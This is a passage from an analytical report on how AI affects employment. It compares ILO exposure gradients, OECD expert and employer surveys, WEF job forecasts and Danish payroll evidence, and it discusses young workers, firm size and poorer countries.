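In the same paper, Gmyrek and colleagues examine whether workers could use AI even if it suited their jobs. They combined the index with data on internet access for 49 countries, using a statistical model to predict access where surveys didn't record it. They counted 441.8 million jobs in gradients 1 and 2, of which 66.9 million, or 15 percent, are held by people without internet access. The true gap is probably larger, because many low-income countries lack good data.

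In Mali, 12 percent of workers have jobs exposed to AI, but only a tenth of them are online, so 1.2 percent of all workers are both exposed to AI and able to use it. Nearly all shop sales assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent in Guinea-Bissau.

Lack of access gives much less protection from automation, because the jobs most at risk are mostly office jobs that already depend on computers. In low-income countries, 13.2 percent of workers with a college education are in gradients 3 and 4, and 72 percent of them are online. The researchers conclude that poorer countries may feel the disruption before they see the productivity gains.

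AI can displace even workers who are not online, since an employer or a foreign client can adopt it. The 2026 paper cites a study by Betai and Chen (2025) of a large online labour marketplace where most clients are in rich countries and many workers are in poorer ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of service jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by an average of 39 percent and the value of the contracts by 48 percent.

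Tasks within the same occupation also differ between countries. Gmyrek and colleagues used surveys from 46 countries to compare how much people use computers, solve problems, deal with others and do manual work. Workers in poorer countries did much less of the analytical work that generative AI affects most. When the researchers adjusted the exposure scores for this difference, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka dropped in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They concluded that standard scores probably overstate exposure in poorer countries.

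The size of this adjustment is uncertain. The researchers inferred how much analytical work people do from how much they use computers in the countries covered by the World Bank's skills survey, which are mostly poorer. They assumed the two are related as they are in the richer countries covered by the OECD's survey. Other research supports an adjustment in the same direction. Lewandowski, Madoń and Park (2025), in *Workers’ Exposure to AI Across Development Stages*, adapted the Felten index to 108 countries and found that workers in low-income countries were about 0.8 US standard deviations less exposed than those in high-income countries, largely because their tasks differed within occupations. Their measure also relies partly on predictions.

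The 2026 paper adjusts average scores without re-sorting occupations into gradients, so it does not provide a corrected split between automation and augmentation. But the 2023 estimate that 10.4 percent of jobs in low-income countries have augmentation potential is weaker because some of those workers can't get online and others do less of the work that AI could help with. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, vehicle drivers make up a large part of the plant and machine operators in gradients 1 and 2, and it is unclear how much a text generator would help them.

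Automation could also do harm that exposure shares don't measure. Office jobs helped women in today's rich countries enter paid work and gave many young people their first job. If AI does that work from the start, poorer countries may never create as many of these jobs, a danger the researchers call a "white-collar bypass". Statistics don't count the people who would have held those jobs as displaced workers.

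### Do the remaining tasks protect workers?

"Augmentation potential" means only that AI could do some of an occupation's tasks while people do the others. The scores don't measure how much more productive a worker becomes, or whether customers will buy enough extra output to keep everyone employed. The 2025 paper acknowledges that employers may need fewer workers even where full automation is unlikely. It also warns that the remaining tasks could make up a job that nobody wants or could sustain.

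Tasks that remain today may not remain for long. Suppose AI gets better at the three low-scoring tasks in invented occupation B, while the fourth stays at 0.80:

| | Task scores | Mean | Spread | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.10, 0.20, 0.80, 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Better AI | 0.40, 0.50, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 3 |
| Better still | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 4 |

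The occupation goes from the strongest case for augmentation to the strongest case for automation, even though its workers do the same work. Weighting tasks equally can hide a similar problem. If the task that scores 0.80 takes up 60 percent of the working day and the other three share the rest equally, B's time-weighted mean is 0.56, high enough for gradient 3.

The best defence of the ILO's approach is the finding by Hampole and colleagues that demand for labour falls with the average exposure of workers' tasks but rises with the variation in exposure between those tasks. Someone with one task at 0.9 and another at 0.1 can hand over the first to AI and concentrate on the second. Someone with two tasks at 0.5 has the same average exposure but no low-exposure task to concentrate on.

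The result suggests that B's workers should do better than A's. Demand for B's workers still might not grow, because the harm from average exposure could outweigh the benefit of the spread. The result supports using both numbers, but not the particular cut-offs in the ILO index.

Young workers seem to be doing worse than others. Gmyrek and colleagues cite the August 2025 version of a US study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by around 13 percent relative to their less exposed peers, after controlling for conditions at each firm. Employers mostly cut jobs rather than wages, and the fall was concentrated in occupations more open to automation than augmentation, which supports the distinction the ILO researchers are trying to draw between the two.

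However, the ILO index gives everyone in an occupation the same scores, so it can't be used to explain why the youngest would suffer most. One possible reason is that firms divide tasks by seniority. If a firm gives B's 0.80 task to graduates and the other three to experienced staff, the occupation still has a spread of 0.27 and stays in gradient 1. But the graduates do only the task AI does well, so they are as exposed as anyone in A.

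## What experts, employers and workers tell the OECD and the World Economic Forum

The IMF and ILO researchers score occupations by their exposure to AI, while the OECD and the WEF mostly ask people. The OECD has asked AI experts which skills machines can replicate, and has asked employers and workers what happened after their workplaces adopted AI. The WEF asks large employers what they expect over the next five years. Employers can consider wages, costs and customers, which exposure scores leave out. But they can be wrong about what they will do and about why their headcount changed.

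### The OECD's 27 percent

The OECD's *Employment Outlook 2023* estimated that about 27 percent of employment in OECD countries is in occupations at the highest risk of automation. The method comes from a 2022 working paper by Lassébie and Quintini, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*. They surveyed experts from several fields of AI research on how far machines could automate about 100 skills and abilities, then used O*NET to see which occupations require them. The *Outlook* counts an occupation as at highest risk if it relies on more than 25 highly automatable skills and abilities. The 27 percent is not comparable with the IMF's 40 percent, which measures exposure rather than risk.

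Farming and construction rank high because the experts considered automation technologies in general, including robots, but recent AI is more relevant to the work of managers and other skilled professionals. Lassébie and Quintini found that machines can now replicate several high-level cognitive skills, but that skilled jobs remain at lower risk because they also require skills that machines can't replicate.

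Even in the occupations at highest risk of automation, Lassébie and Quintini rate only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities as highly automatable, so people would still have to supply the rest. The paper concludes that these jobs will not disappear completely, but that workers will need to retrain as technology takes over several tasks. That is closer to augmentation than to the automation of a whole job, though employers might still need fewer people.

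The range doesn't quite fit the cut-off. An occupation with 26 highly automatable skills out of about 100 has a share of about 26 percent, so it is unclear how any occupation above the cut-off could have a share of only 18 percent. The share may give more weight to the skills that matter most in an occupation, which could explain the difference.

The estimate is also old. The paper came out in 2022, so the experts gave their ratings before anyone had much experience of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of that November. The employment data are even older, since Pearson (2025), a presentation by an OECD deputy director, dates the 27 percent to 2019. But politicians still cite it in discussions of AI. In September 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly adopted a draft resolution, PACE (2026), that quotes the 27 percent in a paragraph on AI's impact on employment.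 The OECD encourages this use of the number in *Using AI in the workplace*, which introduces it with the words "Taking the effect of AI into account".

### What workers said before ChatGPT

The *Outlook* also reported on OECD surveys of over 5,000 workers and over 2,000 employers, run in early 2022. All were in finance or manufacturing, in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the UK and the US. According to Pearson, 79 percent of workers said AI had improved their performance and 63 percent said they enjoyed their job more because of it.

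About three in five workers nevertheless worried about losing their job to AI within ten years. *The impact of AI on the workplace*, which presents the main findings, describes workers and employers as generally very positive about performance and working conditions, but says job loss "should be closely monitored". An analyst who can finish a report in half the time with AI may like the tool and still wonder whether the firm needs as many analysts. Workers also worried about more intense work, the collection of their data and growing inequality.

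The positive answers come from surveys that excluded anyone who had lost a job to AI and left the industry, so the surveys were better suited to detecting changes in job quality than displacement. Many employers also reported barriers to adopting AI at the time. In Pearson's summary, 55 percent cited high costs, 42 percent a lack of skills and 22 percent government regulation.

### The 2026 surveys

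The OECD repeated the surveys in 2026 with new questionnaires and a much larger sample.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | over 2,000 | over 8,000 |
| Workers | over 5,000 | over 22,000 |
| Countries | 7 | 13, of which 11 in the employer survey |
| Sectors | Finance and manufacturing | Wider coverage |

The OECD lists the 13 countries as Australia, Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Luxembourg, Poland, Spain, Switzerland, the UK and the US. Belgium and Poland were in the worker survey only. *The employment impact of AI*, the OECD's December 2026 brief, refers to 14 countries, and it is unclear why. Only five countries were in both rounds, so a change in the overall averages may reflect the new sample rather than the spread of AI.

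The brief concludes that the results "do not point to widespread AI-driven job displacement today". Few firms said that AI had played a major role in reducing their headcount. Kommersant's *ИИ редко приводит к увольнениям* (2026), a Russian news report on the preliminary results, gives the numbers:

| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employers that use AI | Increased headcount in the past year | 39% |
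| Employers that use AI | Reduced headcount in the past year | 11% |
| Other employers | Reduced headcount in the past year | 12% |
| Employers that use AI | Expect it to have no effect on headcount in the next year | 71% |
| Workers | Know of AI-related cuts at their employer | 8% |
| Workers | Seriously fear losing their job to AI in the next year | 16% |

Employers that use AI were about as likely to have cut staff as those that don't. This is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that AI had no effect on jobs, because growing firms may be more likely to invest in it. A firm that increased its staff by 4 percent with AI, but would have increased it by 10 percent without AI, would not be counted as having cut staff.

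The brief finds a larger risk for early-career and low-skilled workers and for those at large employers. Among firms that linked job cuts to AI, 47 percent said the cuts had affected junior staff more than experienced staff. This group must be small, because even if all 8,000 or so employers used AI, 11 percent of them would be about 900, and only some of those linked their cuts to AI.

Juniors may suffer more because of how these firms cut jobs. According to Kommersant, 38 percent only froze hiring, 28 percent only laid people off and 31 percent did both, so about 69 percent used a hiring freeze and 59 percent used layoffs. A freeze falls mainly on people looking for their first job. A survey of the firm's workers misses these people, and the 8 percent who know of AI-related cuts may not count vacancies the firm never advertised.

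The finding about low-skilled workers is harder to reconcile with the exposure indices, which give high scores to many office jobs and low scores to most manual work. It may partly reflect general insecurity, since young people and those without secondary education were more likely to fear losing their job to AI. The finding about large employers could partly reflect the fact that they have more departments where a cut could happen. If each department has a 2 percent chance of an AI-related cut, a firm with one department has a 2 percent chance of reporting any cuts, and a firm with 20 departments has a 33 percent chance ($1 - 0.98^{20}$), even though each worker's risk is the same.

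The brief fits what the OECD had said earlier in the year. In June, it saw "no signs of widespread labour displacement" from AI, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *OECD warns of 'scarring effects,' recession scenarios*. In August, the OECD (2026) acknowledged that unemployment among young people, especially graduates, was rising relative to that of other workers, but said its evidence did not show that AI was responsible. The trend began before ChatGPT, and young people are usually among the first to suffer when hiring slows. This doesn't contradict the December finding about junior staff, because AI-related cuts can fall mostly on the young and still be too few to explain youth unemployment across the OECD. The US evidence on young workers in exposed occupations is compatible with both findings.

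### How the WEF turns expectations into jobs

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts changes in employment up to 2030. The Forum surveyed over 1,000 employers, with more than 14 million workers in total, across 55 economies and 22 industry groups. It then applied the employers' expected growth rates to employment data. For example, if employers expect to have 5 percent fewer bank tellers and the data contain two million, the forecast is a loss of 100,000 jobs.

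The surveyed employers average about 14,000 workers each, and only about 18 of them represent each economy. Scaling up their answers relies on the strong assumption that smaller firms expect the same changes. A firm with 30 employees may have one bookkeeper who also answers the phone, while a multinational has whole departments of people doing similar work and can afford its own AI systems.

The WEF asked the same employers how they divide tasks between people and technology, a split it calls the human-machine frontier:

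| Who does the task | 2025 | Expected in 2030 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly people | 47% | about 33% | −14 |
| Mainly technology | 22% | about 33% | +11 |
| Both together | 30% | about 33% | +3 |

Tasks done mainly by technology correspond to automation, and tasks done by people and technology together correspond to augmentation. Automation accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points by which human-only work is expected to shrink. The WEF, using unrounded figures, puts automation's share slightly above 80 percent. This balance is much less reassuring than the ILO's, although the WEF counts tasks and the ILO counts jobs.

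The table gives only net changes, which can hide a lot of movement. Suppose ten points of work move from people to people working with technology, seven points then move from that combined category to technology alone, and four points move directly from people to technology. The totals match the table, but most of the work that people lose is augmented first. The survey can't distinguish this path from direct automation, though workers would experience the two very differently.

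The WEF points out that these are shares of tasks, not amounts of work. People and machines may both get more done in 2030, so a smaller human share doesn't mean that people will run out of things to do. That's fair, but if a shared task counts as half human, the human share falls from about 63 to 50 percent, and total work has to grow by a quarter in five years for people to do as much as they do now. That may be possible if machines take on a great deal of low-value work that nobody does today, but it isn't a safe assumption, and the survey doesn't test it.

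### Why the job totals say little about AI

The WEF's best-known forecast is that employers will create 170 million jobs by 2030 and eliminate 92 million, a net gain of 78 million. It attributes only a small part of this to AI and information processing, which it expects to create 11 million jobs and displace 9 million, a net gain of 2 million among the 1.2 billion formal jobs in its data. It expects robots and autonomous systems to displace 5 million more jobs than they create, so the two technologies together would reduce employment by about 3 million.

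Most of the 78 million jobs therefore have other causes, such as population change, wider internet access and investment to cut carbon emissions. Farmworkers alone account for 34 million additional jobs, while trade restrictions and slow growth reduce the total. The total therefore does not show that AI creates more jobs than it destroys.

About 40 percent of employers in the 2025 report expect to reduce their workforce where AI can automate tasks. That is a share of employers, not of jobs at risk. An employer with 14,000 staff that closes a team of 50 counts the same as one that dismisses half its workers, and either could hire elsewhere in the business and not shrink overall. In the same survey, 77 percent planned to retrain existing staff to work with AI, so many employers must be planning to do both.

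The 2023 edition, which surveyed 803 companies, forecast a net loss:

| | 2023 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast period | 2023–2027 | 2025–2030 |
| Jobs in the data | 673 million | 1.2 billion |
| Jobs created | 69 million | 170 million |
| Jobs lost | 83 million | 92 million |
| Net change | −14 million (−2%) | +78 million (+7%) |

AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, yet the forecast went from a small loss to a sizeable gain. The two totals can't show whether employers became more optimistic about AI, because the second dataset is almost twice as large and the period is different.

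Employers seem to have automated more slowly than they forecast. In the WEF's 2020 report, they said machines did 33 percent of tasks and would do 47 percent by 2025. The 2023 report put the share at 34 percent and lowered the forecast to 42 percent by 2027. The 2025 report adds a third category for tasks shared by people and machines. If half of each shared task counts as machine work, machines did about 37 percent, a rise of about four percentage points rather than the 14 employers had expected.

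This makes the forecast for 2030 look too high. But the employers in the 2025 report answered before AI could handle tasks that take a day, so past overestimates of earlier technology are only weak evidence that employers are overestimating AI.

The WEF's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (January 2026) sets out four scenarios for 2030 that differ in how fast AI advances and how well prepared workers are. In the "Age of Displacement", AI improves faster than people can retrain, and employers automate. In the "Co-Pilot Economy", AI progress is slower, workers have the skills they need, and augmentation is more common. In a survey the WEF also reported, 54 percent of executives expected AI to displace existing jobs, 24 percent expected it to create new ones and 12 percent expected it to raise wages. The executives were commenting on the economy as a whole, and people may be more pessimistic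 about that than about their own firm.

### Do employers know what AI is doing to their workforce?

Employers say they expect small job cuts at their own firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives said it had had no impact on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent, which is consistent with output growing less than productivity. Employees at such firms expected AI to increase employment by 0.5 percent.

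The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which may limit how well they can judge it. Their forecast also covers only existing firms, so it misses any jobs at new companies that AI makes possible.

Payroll records can be used to check what employers say about the past. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) linked a Danish survey of firms' technology use to monthly records of every wage payment. It compared employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's earlier trend, and did the same for firms that had not adopted AI. Relative to non-adopters, employment at the adopters was 6 percent further below trend after two years and 11 percent further below by late 2025.

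Employment at the adopters fell below trend because they hired less, not because they laid people off. In occupations exposed to AI, it was 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Wages did not change. An employer that grows more slowly than it otherwise would have may truthfully tell a survey that AI has not reduced its headcount, so the Danish result and the employers' answers could both be right.

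The findings conflict more clearly on firm size. The whole Danish effect comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, whereas the OECD finds more risk at large employers and the WEF mostly surveys them. If Denmark is typical, the WEF survey mostly misses the firms where the effect occurs. But Denmark is one country, and firms don't adopt AI at random. If some small firms adopted it at the end of a period of fast growth, their hiring would probably have slowed anyway, and comparing it with their earlier hiring would exaggerate the effect of AI.

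Bonin and colleagues also found that the effect is too small to show up in total Danish employment. Industries exposed to AI lost jobs, but firms' adoption of AI explains only about a quarter of the loss. German employers attribute even less of the shortage of first jobs to AI. The ifo Institut's *Jeder dritte Personalverantwortliche stellt aktuell keine Berufseinsteigenden mehr ein* (2026) reports that 29 percent of HR managers in a December 2026 survey were hiring no entry-level staff, but only 4 percent of those, or about 1 percent of all the managers, gave AI and automation as a reason.

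The WEF and the OECD have reasonable answers to some of these objections. The WEF presents its numbers as employers' expectations and supplements them with data from the payroll company ADP, the training platform Coursera and the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn. These data can reveal shifts in hiring or skills that the surveyed employers miss, though the survey sample is still weighted towards large firms. The OECD describes its 2026 data as representative and comparable across countries, and it asks workers as well as managers, so it does not depend on one side's account. Employers' answers are also useful because employers decide whom to hire, and no exposure index measures their intentions.
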